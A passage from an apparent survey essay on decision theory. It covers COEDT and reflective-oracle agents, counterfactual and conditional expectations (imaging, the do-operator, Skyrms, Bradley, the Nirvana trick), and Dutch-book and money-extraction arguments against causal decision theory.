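The second chooser picks 1 only once in 100 cases, and in nine out of ten of those the first takes 0. The expected utility is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 given that the second picks 1, and almost 0.5 given that it picks 1/2, so the accurate answer is that 1/2 is better. For the first chooser, passing is worth about 0.5 and taking 0 is worth nothing, so it should pass.

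The same answers remain accurate as all the rare cases become rarer, as long as the first chooser still takes 0 nine times in ten when the second picks 1. In the limit, the first always passes, the second always picks 1/2, and the distribution is reflective. The agent gets 1/2 when it could have had 1. Taylor writes that irrational threats can matter to COEDT "even though they happen with probability 0". The threat here is irrational because the first chooser never has a reason to take 0 and is part of the same agent as the chooser it threatens.

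The threat works only if the two choosers' mistakes are correlated. If their mistakes were independent, the first would still pass about 99 per cent of the time when the second picked 1. Picking 1 would then be worth about 0.99, and the second would pick it. The mistakes can be correlated because both choosers use the same randomly drawn oracle.

Taylor took this feature from earlier work. The set of ordinary reflective oracles is not convex, so a small change in the agents' policies can make the oracle change abruptly. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* therefore introduced distributions over whole oracles, which form a convex set, like the correlated equilibria of a game. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* uses this convexity to show that the set of equilibria depends on the game's parameters in a way that resembles continuity.

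The *MIRIx Stanford report* uses a different limit. It adds a little noise to the programs' oracle calls and takes an oracle that is reflective for the noisy programs. As the noise shrinks, these oracles approach what the report calls a trembling hand reflective oracle. Each oracle in this sequence is accurate about the world it describes, unlike the fully mixed distributions in COEDT. If the noise is also independent between calls, the threat above disappears.

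The order of the choices matters too. Suppose the first chooser can take 1/2 or pass, and the second chooses between 0 and 1. In every fully mixed case, the second correctly picks 1. But if the second wrongly picks 0 in most of the rare cases where the first passes, passing is worth close to 0, and the first takes the 1/2. If the first chooser is instead offered the 1, leaving 0 and 1/2 for the second, it takes the 1 because passing is never worth more than 1/2. But a designer who already knew to put that option first would have little need for the agent to choose.

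Taylor suggests letting the oracle return more than two answers. In a version a reader proposed, the query names the programs for all the actions, and the oracle returns the action with the highest conditional probability of success. A single chooser with the options 0, 1/2 and 1 then gets the answer 1 in every fully mixed case, and no chain remains. But decisions that really occur one after another, or that belong to different agents, cannot be merged this way. Taylor regards the problem as serious in both cases, even when all the agents have the same goal. The problem resembles the folk theorems about repeated games, where players can sustain very bad outcomes if each expects the others to punish any departure.

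### Several COEDT agents

Taylor also asked what happens when several COEDT agents play a game. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives part of the answer. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Mutual cooperation can be reflective. Suppose both agents defect together with small probability e, and each defects alone with probability e². Given that one agent defects, the other has almost certainly defected too, so defecting is worth about 1, while cooperating is worth about 2. Mutual defection can also be reflective with the same payoffs but a different pattern of mistakes. If the most common mistake is for one agent to cooperate alone, cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1.

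If every combination of actions has a positive probability, the test simplifies to whether each agent expects the same payoff from all its actions. Otherwise the oracle would have to recommend the better action with certainty, and the worse one would have probability zero. In this game, one such equilibrium gives a probability of 3/8 to both cooperating, 3/8 to both defecting and 1/8 to each other combination. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5.

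This example also answers another of Taylor's questions by showing that the set of reflective distributions is not convex. In one reflective distribution both agents cooperate, and in another both defect. In the equal-weight average of the two, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Both expectations come from the ratio formula, so no limit can change them. An accurate oracle would always recommend cooperating, but the oracle in the average recommends defecting half the time, so the average is not reflective.

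Philosophers have studied similar equilibria without oracles. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus assume that the players' choices do not cause one another but may be evidence for one another, and let each player maximise conditional expected utility. The *MIRIx Stanford report* defines a similar "evidential equilibrium" as a limit of slightly perturbed equilibria, to avoid dividing by zero.

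### What later work on reflective oracles adds

COEDT covers only finitely many programs, all of which must halt. Taylor asked whether reflective distributions exist for infinitely many programs, as ordinary reflective oracles do. The most thorough recent work on ordinary oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Taylor, 2025), proves that they exist for all probabilistic programs, including those that never halt and those with more than two possible outputs. The proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces.

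Taylor's construction does not automatically carry over to that version. With infinitely many queries there are uncountably many oracles, so no distribution can give each of them a positive probability. One could instead require a positive probability for every finite pattern of answers. But the proof that averaging leaves the graph closed also needs replacing, because it relies on the number d + 1, which is infinite here.

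In the 2025 framework, a conditional probability on an event of probability zero can still be arbitrary. Wyeth and colleagues consider a program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by dividing one probability by another. If the sequence so far has probability zero, the program may never halt, and the oracle then supplies an arbitrary prediction. This doesn't affect their theorem, since the sequence never occurs, but Taylor suspected this same arbitrariness when she set out to replace ordinary oracles.

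Their agents can still respond well to moves that nobody makes. Each player's model of its environment takes the player's actions as an input, much as in physical CDT, so the player never conditions on the probability of its own action. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every computable game has strategies that are best responses to one another even after histories of probability zero. The second chooser in Taylor's counterexample would have to pick 1 whenever it got control if the players used such strategies. This rules out the empty threat, but it doesn't supply the conditional expectations that EDT requires.

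The same work describes an agent closer to EDT, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Its predictions mix all the strategies that programs with access to the oracle can compute, so every finite sequence of actions has a positive probability. When it considers an action, it updates its prediction of what it will do afterwards. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an earlier formula for Self-AIXI left out this update, and that the omission would have made the agent a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. With the update, all its conditional expectations are defined without taking limits. But its expectations for actions it never takes depend on the initial weights, as they do for the self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study.

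Ordinary reflective oracles are also closer to real computers than they seem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which Taylor wrote with Jan Leike and Benya Fallenstein, proves that at least one of them is limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce guesses that approach each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The 2025 work extends this result to programs with more than two outputs. It describes the assumption that all players share one oracle as harder to justify. That assumption is more natural for an agent predicting only itself, as with the two bills.

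Two of Taylor's other questions are about learning. One is whether COEDT can work with logical inductors, whose probabilities change as they calculate, and the other is whether a version of the Troll Bridge problem can defeat it. Such a version is easy to build. Staying put is worth 1/2. The troll asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to cross. If the answer is yes, crossing is worth 1. If it is no, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Suppose the agent almost never crosses, and that when it does, the oracle has usually told the troll no. Crossing is then worth almost 0, so the agent should stay put, which makes "no" the accurate answer. Always staying put is therefore reflective. Always crossing is also reflective, and is worth twice as much. An agent that always stays put has a well-defined belief about crossing, obtained from a limit of fully mixed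 cases, but because of that belief it never crosses a bridge it could have crossed safely if it had always expected to cross.

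## Can counterfactual beliefs be defined without conditional ones?

COEDT uses conditional expectations, and takes limits to define those that the ratio formula leaves undefined. A CDT agent might avoid the problem, because it asks what it would get if it took the 5, not what taking the 5 would be evidence for. Some rules for answering that question work even when the agent is certain that it won't take the 5, but others still divide by the probability of taking it, which is then zero.

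### Moving probability to the nearest world

The philosopher David Lewis introduced a rule called imaging in 1976. When an agent uses it to suppose that it takes the 5, each possible world where it takes the 5 keeps its probability, and every other world's probability moves to the most similar world where the agent takes the 5. Here are three worlds for an agent certain of taking the 10.

| World | Probability | Probability after imaging on taking the 5 |
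|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes the 10, gets 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Takes the 5, gets 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Takes the 5, gets nothing | 0 | 0 |

World 2 is more like world 1 than world 3 is, because bills pay their face value in worlds 1 and 2. All the probability therefore moves to world 2, and cdt(5) = 5. This calculation doesn't divide by the probability of taking the 5, so it doesn't matter that this probability was zero. But the agent needs a ranking of worlds by similarity, and its probabilities don't supply one. If it ranked world 3 as more similar to world 1, it would get cdt(5) = 0.

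Imaging and conditioning can also give different probabilities when both are defined. In an example from Fusco's (2023) *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but bringing it about that you own one makes you poorer. If an agent is certain that its acts don't affect some state of the world, imaging leaves that state's probability unchanged. This is why, in Newcomb's problem, an agent certain of taking both boxes could still value one-boxing at 0.5.

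Sometimes several worlds are equally near. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, considers a rule that divides the probability among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. In his example, a group of diners have eaten badly and wish their taxi driver had taken them to either of the other two restaurants in town. One driver in ten always goes to the third restaurant. The others go to the first eight times in nine and to the second once in nine, so overall the three restaurants get 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the trips.

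Given only that the driver did not go to the first restaurant, the second and third are equally likely. Under imaging, which holds the type of driver fixed, the second is nine times as likely as the third. Pearl's own causal models give neither answer, because we cannot tell from the trips where a driver would go if the first restaurant were ruled out.

If the ordinary drivers always went to the first restaurant, the rule for ties would give 0/0 for their shares of the other two. The same thing happens when an agent is certain of taking the 5, and a slip and a fault are equally near ways of taking the 10. Imaging then needs the same ranking of slips and faults that Popper's axioms do not provide.

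### Nearness in a deterministic world

The ranking is hardest to justify for a deterministic agent. The past and the laws of nature together determine what such an agent does, so any world where it acts differently must have a different past or break a law. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that two statements both seem true: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and if you had chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same way. On standard theories, at least one of them is false. Gallow proposes a theory on which both are true.

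Lewis's ranking holds the past fixed and allows a small violation of the laws just before the act. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed that poses a problem for this ranking. An agent certain of determinism decides whether to raise its arm. The bet is on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that the arm stays down.

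| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keeps its arm down | 1 | −10 |

P is true exactly when the agent keeps its arm down. The agent therefore wins 1 by keeping its arm down and loses 1 by raising it, and the other two payoffs cannot occur. But P concerns the past and the actual laws, so Lewis's ranking holds P fixed whatever the agent does. If p is the probability of P, the counterfactual expectation is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 for raising the arm and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 for keeping it down. The expectation for raising it is higher by 9 for every p. An agent certain that it will keep its arm down has p = 1, so its counterfactual expectation for raising the arm is 10, although it knows that this payoff is impossible.

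One can instead keep the laws and change the past. This gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet, but Kment constructs a similar bet about the laws for which it gives the wrong answer. He proposes following EDT to the extent that the agent thinks facts beyond its influence determine its action, and CDT otherwise. That doesn't help an agent that is certain of determinism and certain that it will keep its arm down, since EDT's ratio formula again gives 0/0 for raising it.

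### Changing one equation

Pearl's do-operator replaces the ranking of worlds with a causal model, which is a set of equations that each determine one variable from its causes. To evaluate do(a), the agent replaces the equation for its action with "the action is a" and leaves the others alone. Pearl calls this "mini-surgery". A model of the two bills needs only two equations:

- bill taken = 10
- payment = face value of the bill taken

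Replacing the first equation with "bill taken = 5" makes the payment 5. The second equation gives the payment for taking the 5 even though no one ever takes it, so an agent that knows the equation needs no probability for taking the 5. AIXI and the physical-CDT agents that use reflective oracles avoid the problem in the same way.

The agent still has to decide which equation to replace. *Decision theory*, a post about how agents evaluate actions they won't take, lists three plausible ways to set up such a model. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which the agent changes the output of its decision procedure instead of its physical movement. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the same procedure, changing the output favours one-boxing, while changing only the movement favours two-boxing.

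An agent that does not know the equations may have to estimate the effect of an action from past cases. The usual method, adjustment, looks at a set of background conditions z that includes every common cause of the action and the result:

P(y | do(a)) = sum over z of P(y | a, z) × P(z)

Suppose a robot's hand is dry on 80 per cent of days and wet on the other 20. When it takes the 10 with a dry hand it gets 10, but with a wet hand it drops the bill half the time, so it gets 5 on average. It takes the 10 on one dry day in ten and on nine wet days in ten. Most of the occasions on which it takes the 10 are therefore wet days:

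edt(10) = (0.08 × 10 + 0.18 × 5) / 0.26, or about 6.5

cdt(10) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

Adjustment gives the wet days their ordinary weight of 20 per cent. But it requires the robot to sometimes take the 10 under every condition that occurs, which statisticians call positivity. If the robot takes the 10 only when its hand is dry, the data give no value for P(y | a, wet), and cdt(10) could be anything from 8 to 10. But edt(10) is exactly 10, since the robot gets 10 whenever it takes that bill. So estimating a counterfactual expectation can require more than defining a conditional one does. If the robot never takes the 10, neither method gives a value for taking it.

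Pearl shows that adjustment is a form of imaging in which worlds with the same z are equally near, and probability moved to equally near worlds is divided in proportion to the probability they already have. For each z, imaging moves a total probability of P(not a, z) to the worlds with that z where the agent takes a. The worlds among these with result y receive a share P(y | a, z) of it. They already had probability P(y | a, z) × P(a, z), so they end up with P(y | a, z) × P(z), which is one term in the sum above. If the agent never takes a when z holds, the share is 0/0, which is undefined.

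### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms defended a version of CDT for agents that are unsure how the world responds to their acts. A causal hypothesis K describes fully how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The agent averages over these hypotheses:

cdt(a) = sum over K of P(K) × E(U | a and K)

The weights are the ordinary probabilities P(K), so taking action a does not count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. But the last term is still a conditional expectation. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) points out that the formula has a value only if "a and K" has a positive probability whenever K does.

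Suppose an agent thinks the 10 is genuine with probability 0.9 and forged with probability 0.1, and is certain that it will take the 5. It then assigns probability zero both to taking a genuine 10 and to taking a forged 10. The formula needs an expectation conditional on each of these events, but the ratio formula can't provide either because it would divide by zero.

Lewis replied that an agent should never be so certain, because absolute certainty amounts to a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". This rules out by assumption the case of an agent that has proved what it will do. Rabinowicz also objects that an open mind may not be enough. The agent may take seriously a world in which it cannot do a. In that case "a and K" may be impossible, and even an open-minded agent would give it probability zero. But it can still make sense to ask what would probably have happened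 if the agent had done a.

Howard Sobel's version of CDT allows counterfactual beliefs to be defined without conditional ones. Each world comes with the chances of the outcomes if the agent were to do *a*, and these chances can exist even in worlds where the agent does not or cannot do *a*. Listwa (2018) argues in *The faulty signal problem* that Lewis's formula fails to give a recommendation in a broader class of cases than Rabinowicz had recognised. Listwa traces the failure to Lewis's use of conditioning, which treats the agent as producing evidence, and concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging.

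A simpler repair is to make each K specific enough to determine the outcome of every act. *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture notes on causal decision theory, defines the hypotheses this way. In the example, "genuine" now means that taking the 10 would bring 10, and "forged" means that it would bring nothing. The agent can calculate cdt(10) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 without conditioning on taking the 10. If the result depends on luck, K can specify the chance of each outcome instead.

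The missing belief is now part of P(K). While the agent keeps taking the 5, both hypotheses predict the same payments, so those payments never change the 0.9. Unless the agent has other evidence, such as having seen other people spend similar bills, the figure of 9 depends on its initial opinion about an act it never performs.

### Two ways of supposing something false

Joyce treats conditional and counterfactual expectations as the results of two kinds of supposition. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) develop this view with an example. If we suppose that Richard Nixon did in fact press the nuclear button one night in the 1970s, we conclude that a failsafe must have stopped the launch, since there was no nuclear war. If we suppose instead that he had pressed it, we conclude that the Soviet Union would have retaliated and a terrible war would have followed.

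On this view, EDT and CDT have the same formula. Each averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes a, but EDT supposes this in the first way and CDT in the second. Neither kind of supposition is derived from the other, so each needs its own rule when P(a) = 0. The Nixon example is a reason to think both rules exist, because people are confident that he never pressed the button and can still suppose in either way that he did.

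For the first kind, the usual rule is Stalnaker's thesis. It concerns statements such as "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5", and in Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, it reads:

P(if A, then B) = P(B | A), provided P(A) > 0

Lewis showed that the thesis cannot hold for every rational set of beliefs when "if A, then B" always expresses the same proposition. Schultheis accepts a weaker version, in which the proposition depends on the information available in the context. Both versions keep the proviso, so neither applies to an agent that is certain it won't take the 5.

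Skyrms proposed a rule for counterfactual beliefs. The probability that B would have happened if A had happened is the expected chance of B given A, just before A could have happened. Chance here is an objective feature of the world, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose you didn't toss a coin, and you think its chance of heads was equally likely to have been 30 or 60 per cent. Your probability that it would have landed heads if tossed is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

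You can use this rule even if you are certain that you did not toss the coin, because it requires only that A had a positive chance, and P(A) can be zero. This is enough for a person who might have acted otherwise, but a deterministic program never had any chance of taking the 5. For cases where A has no chance, Schultheis mentions two remedies without choosing between them. One uses Popper functions for chances, and the other uses a suitably related hypothetical distribution that gives A a positive probability.

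An agent could also use the chances from an earlier time, when the action might still have happened. Elstein and Williams show the danger of this with a prisoner named Rhodri, who is in a well-guarded tower and makes no attempt to escape. If he tried today, he would almost certainly fail. But last night he could have planned to drug the guards, and an attempt today was much more likely if he made that plan. Judged by last night's chances, an attempt today would probably succeed, because he would probably have prepared for it. The earlier chances give the action a value, but that value depends on the unusual ways the action might have come about, as with the faulty arm that made the 10 look worthless.

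Schultheis also shows that Skyrms's rule cannot be right in general. If you learned that the untossed coin would have landed heads, the rule would require you to be certain that its chance of heads was 1. If you learned that it would not have landed heads, you would have to be certain that the chance was 0. So before learning either, you must give probability 0.45 to the chance being 1 and 0.55 to its being 0, which contradicts your belief that the chance was 30 or 60 per cent. Schultheis replaces the rule with a context-dependent one.

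Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, raises a different objection. If you decline to bet that a fair coin will land heads, and it does, it then seems certain that you would have won if you had bet, since betting would not have affected the toss. But before the toss, the chance of winning given a bet was only one half. Bradley replaces that chance with the opinion of an imaginary expert who reasons perfectly and knows everything that anyone could know at the time. Your probability that B would have happened if A had should equal your expectation of the expert's probability of B given A.

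The expert knows that you did not bet, and so conditions on an event with probability zero. Bradley accepts this and relies on a theory of conditional probability that permits it, such as Alfréd Rényi's. He agrees that the expert's unconditional probabilities do not imply the answer. The expert finds the answer by reasoning that the coin lands the same way whether or not you bet. For the two bills, the expert can reason that the 5 is worth 5 whether or not the agent takes it. Bradley's account therefore defines counterfactual beliefs by conditional ones, and the expert uses causal knowledge to set those conditional beliefs when the condition has probability zero.

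### Unlimited reward for a wrong prediction

Some researchers have tried to let an agent's hypotheses predict its own action without giving that action a probability. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy says that an agent does not fit among its own hypotheses because it has to work with all of them, which takes more computation than any one of them describes. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped to develop, deals with such gaps in an agent's hypotheses by letting the agent consider a set of hypotheses and judge each option by its worst case across the set.

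The "Nirvana trick" adapts this method to hypotheses that include a prediction of the agent's action. If the agent takes a different action, it gets unlimited reward under that hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 and gets 5 | 5 | unlimited |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Worst case | 5 | 10 |

The agent takes the 10. It never receives the unlimited reward, which serves only to keep a hypothesis from counting against an action that contradicts it. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the worst case is 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. It assigns a value to both actions without dividing by the probability of either.

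The trick depends on worst-case reasoning. If the agent averaged over the hypotheses instead, any positive probability of a wrong prediction would make an action's value infinite. For the same reason, a predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time needs special treatment, such as supposing that it always predicts correctly but sometimes fills the box wrongly.

In Newcomb's problem, the trick leads to the same choice as EDT when a wrong prediction has probability zero. Like conditioning, it evaluates an action using only the hypotheses that agree with that action. The two methods differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a much larger sum to an agent that would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, an EDT agent refuses to pay, but an infra-Bayesian agent pays because it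 chooses the policy that was best before the toss.

The value of an untaken action still depends on which hypotheses are in the set. If none of them predicts that the agent takes the 10, the agent assigns unlimited reward to taking it and so takes it, much as the chicken rule requires. But an agent whose hypotheses all predict that it leaves the red door closed will open the door for the same reason. Adding hypotheses can cause the opposite error. If the set for the two bills also includes "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing", the worst case for the 10 falls to 0. The agent then takes the 5 and never tests that hypothesis.

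## Why should the two agree for actions that are sometimes taken?

Most rules for counterfactual suppositions let cdt(a) and edt(a) differ even when both have a value. Abram Demski argues that they should be equal for every action the agent has some chance of taking. His main argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. It concerns CDT in the broad sense, so it applies to any rule for counterfactuals.

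### A bet bought before the choice and sold during it

Suppose a predictor has either put 10 in a box or left it empty, and tends to leave it empty if it expects the agent to take the box. The agent gives probability 0.2 to taking the box. It gives probability 0.6 to the box being full, but only 0.2 conditional on taking it. If a is taking the box, then edt(a) = 0.2 × 10 = 2. A physical-CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change the contents, so cdt(a) = 0.6 × 10 = 6.

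Just before the choice, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays 6 − U if the agent takes the box and nothing otherwise, where U is what the agent finds inside. Given that the agent takes the box, the bet pays 6 − 2 = 4 on average. The agent has a 0.2 chance of taking the box, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in advance, and the agent buys it for 0.6.

As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.3. The agent can combine this sale with either action, so it evaluates the sale as part of its choice, using its counterfactual expectations. It expects that it would find 6 if it took the box, so the bet seems worth 6 − 6 = 0 in that case. If it left the box, the bet would pay nothing. Either way, the agent prefers to sell.

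| | Takes the box | Leaves the box |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the bet | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Value of the bet while considering this action | 0 | 0 |
| Sells the bet back | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Result of the two trades | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The agent has lost 0.3 for certain. If edt(a) were higher than cdt(a), the bookmaker would offer the opposite bet, which pays U − cdt(a). The bookmaker can extract at most just under P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, which is 0.8 here, so the agent can lose only a little when the action is rare. If the two expectations are equal, the bet is worth nothing at either time and the scheme fails.

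An agent that foresaw the second offer would refuse to pay 0.6 for the first bet, because it would know that it was going to sell the bet for 0.3 whatever it did. But the bookmaker can make the second offer whether or not the agent bought the first bet. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it 0.3 in return for a promise to pay 6 − U if it takes the box. The agent will accept, because at that moment the promise seems to cost nothing. Beforehand, it values the promise at −0.8, so it expects to lose 0.5 on the deal. Buying the first bet for 0.6 cancels the promise and limits the loss to 0.3, so even an agent with foresight buys it.

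Demski's first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, already had an unconditional second offer, but its bets came in the opposite order. It used the Death in Damascus problem, in which Death has predicted where the agent will go and is waiting there. The agent can stay or run. A physical-CDT agent that is evenly torn between the two gives itself a 50 per cent chance of escape, so while choosing, it pays 1 for a bet that pays 3 if it survives. Once it has acted, it is sure that Death has found it, and it accepts 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5. The scheme does not work against EDT, though Demski was unsure how much that should count in EDT's favour.

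Alex Appel objected that a bet can change the choice it is about. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the left path, worth 0, to the right path, worth −10, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged it, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Then cdt(right) is −10 and edt(right) is about −1,010. A bet large enough to make the agent go right would also make going right the sensible choice, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. The revised version doesn't need to change what the agent does, because the agent values the bet at zero while it chooses and so has no reason from the bet to prefer either action.

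### What the bets assume

The argument works only if P(a) is above zero. Otherwise edt(a) may be undefined, and a bet conditional on a has zero expected value before the agent acts.

The argument also requires bets that don't change the probabilities of the actions. One reader doubted this, since owning a bet that pays only if the agent acts in a certain way might affect how the agent acts. Spohn and Levi raised a similar difficulty about tickets that pay if the agent takes the 5. Demski replies that the bookmaker can multiply every payment by 0.001, so that the bet matters less than anything else at stake unless two actions are exactly tied. He adds that Dutch book arguments always treat bets as independent of what they are about. He concedes that this is not fully convincing, and that different laws of probability might hold for things an agent controls, though he doesn't know what those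 laws would be.

Finally, the agent must value the bet by its ordinary conditional expectations before it chooses and by its counterfactual expectations while it chooses. Another reader objected that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for believing, so an agent can use the figure of 6 to pick an action without believing that it will find 6 in the box. But selling the bet is also a choice, between "take the box" and "take the box and sell", and CDT ranks these options by their counterfactual expectations, whatever the agent believes.

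### Where does the uncertainty come from?

Alex Mennen thinks the argument fails once we ask why the agent gives taking the box a probability of 0.2.

Perhaps it explores. The agent prefers some other prize, but one time in five a random device makes it take the box. It buys the bet for 0.6 and, when it chooses, picks "take the other prize and sell". If the device overrides this choice, the agent takes the box while it still owns the bet, which is then worth 4 on average. Its average result from the trades is

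−0.6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

So the bookmaker loses money. Even if the agent could decide whether to sell when the device overrides it, it would keep the bet, because its estimate of 6 was for taking the box on purpose, which it is not doing.

The uncertainty could also come from information that has not yet arrived. Suppose the other prize is a cheque, and the agent sees the amount only after buying the bet. If the amount is small, the agent realises it will take the box, and its probability that the box is full falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Its counterfactual expectation for the box falls to 2, so the bet is now worth 4 and the agent keeps it. If the amount is large, the agent sells the bet and takes the cheque. It again gains 0.44 on average.

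Demski agrees that the argument covers only actions that still have positive probability just before the choice. But he thinks agents are often in this position, even deterministic ones. A logical inductor is uncertain about its own beliefs, so an agent that relies on one usually can't tell in advance which action will have the highest expectation. He also replies that CDT is supposed to be advice for every agent, including those that explore. The exploring agent makes money only because the device stops it from selling. CDT ranks "take the box and sell" above "take the box", and an agent that always followed this ranking would lose 0.3 for certain.

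On this second reply, the fault lies with CDT rather than the agent, but that holds only if CDT gives that advice to an agent that isn't controlling its own hand. Another reader suggested treating the output of the decision procedure as the action, and anything that interferes afterwards as part of the environment. For the robot whose arm sometimes slips, the conditional expectation of 4 is then for its arm taking the 10, while the counterfactual expectation of 10 is for deciding to take it. If the robot never decides to take the 10, it has no conditional expectation for that decision, so a bookmaker has no gap to exploit. Mennen's objection therefore succeeds against cases where the two numbers describe different events. It doesn't help an agent that is still unsure which option it will choose and can attach a sale to any of them.

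### Has the agent simply learned something?

Demski argues that the agent can't justify valuing the bet differently the second time by saying it now knows it is taking the box. It has observed nothing new between the two offers, and considering an action is different from knowing that one will take it. Even new information wouldn't excuse the loss. It can be sensible to buy an umbrella and sell it at a loss after hearing that the week will be dry, but not if one would have sold it at a loss whatever the forecast. The bookmaker has no inside information either, since it needs only P(a), cdt(a) and edt(a), all of which the agent knows, and doesn't have to predict the choice.

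A defender of CDT can instead say that a rational agent knows what it will do. Every other action then has probability zero, and the argument applies only to the action the agent takes. The equality is hard to deny for that action, because if an agent is certain it will do A, supposing A should change nothing, so P(X | do(A)) = P(X). In Newcomb's problem, EDT and physical CDT already agree about two-boxing when the agent is certain it will two-box.

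Demski accepts this, but he points out that philosophers often judge a decision theory by its advice to agents who don't follow it. A standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion, in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer without causing it. It is hard to see how an agent that followed either EDT or CDT could be in this situation. Someone who uses such cases against EDT can't dismiss the Dutch book by saying that a perfect follower of CDT would never face it. Nate Soares rejects this way of judging decision theories altogether, so on his view Demski's reply fails.

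The most general objection is that the Dutch book only shows that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent may want its later self to choose differently from how it will choose. This was already known, and EDT has the same fault in some problems. Demski replies that EDT avoids this inconsistency when payoffs depend only on the actions the agent takes, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. If everything that might happen is drawn as a branching tree, an action affects which branch the agent follows but not the payoffs on other branches. So, viewed from the start, an action's contribution to the expected payoff is its later conditional expectation multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of facing Newcomb's problem, one-boxing contributes 4.75 and two-boxing 0.75, and the agent will still rank one-boxing higher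 when it faces the problem.

One can defend CDT by asking instead whether the agent would want to intervene on its later choice after the predictor has filled the boxes. A physical-CDT agent is consistent by this test, because it wants to two-box both then and when it chooses. But the same agent would want to commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction, so Demski finds this version of consistency less useful.

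### Two boxes from an accurate seller

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) need no side bets in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, because their problem already contains the gap between the two expectations. A seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75 per cent accurate.

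Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money with probability 0.25, so edt is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 and EDT recommends buying neither. A physical-CDT buyer uses the probabilities it assigns to the contents before taking its own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box.

P(money in first box) + P(money in second box) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

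The two probabilities sum to at least 1, so at least one box contains the money with probability 1/2 or more. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The buyer therefore buys it, loses 25 cents on average, and regrets the purchase as soon as it has paid.

An average loss might not persuade someone who disputes how to calculate the average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, so it treats that choice like any other uncertain event. It knows it will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

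As with Demski's bets, the agent values the same action differently depending on whether the action is still in the future or is being chosen now. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against physical CDT, and they say two-boxing is one of the things a reader might have to give up. Demski concludes only that the two expectations should agree, so he might accept a CDT agent that accounts for logical links.

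The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens a defender's possible objection that nobody can predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts 2.10 dollars in a box, the buyer's cdt for one of the boxes is at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = 0.05, while its edt is 0.45 × 2.10 − 1, or about −0.06. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost against human players, over some 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

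A buyer who chooses by tossing a coin is harder to predict, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing one. A seller who can see the toss can empty both boxes in response. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a physical-CDT buyer won't do it.

### Replies from defenders of CDT

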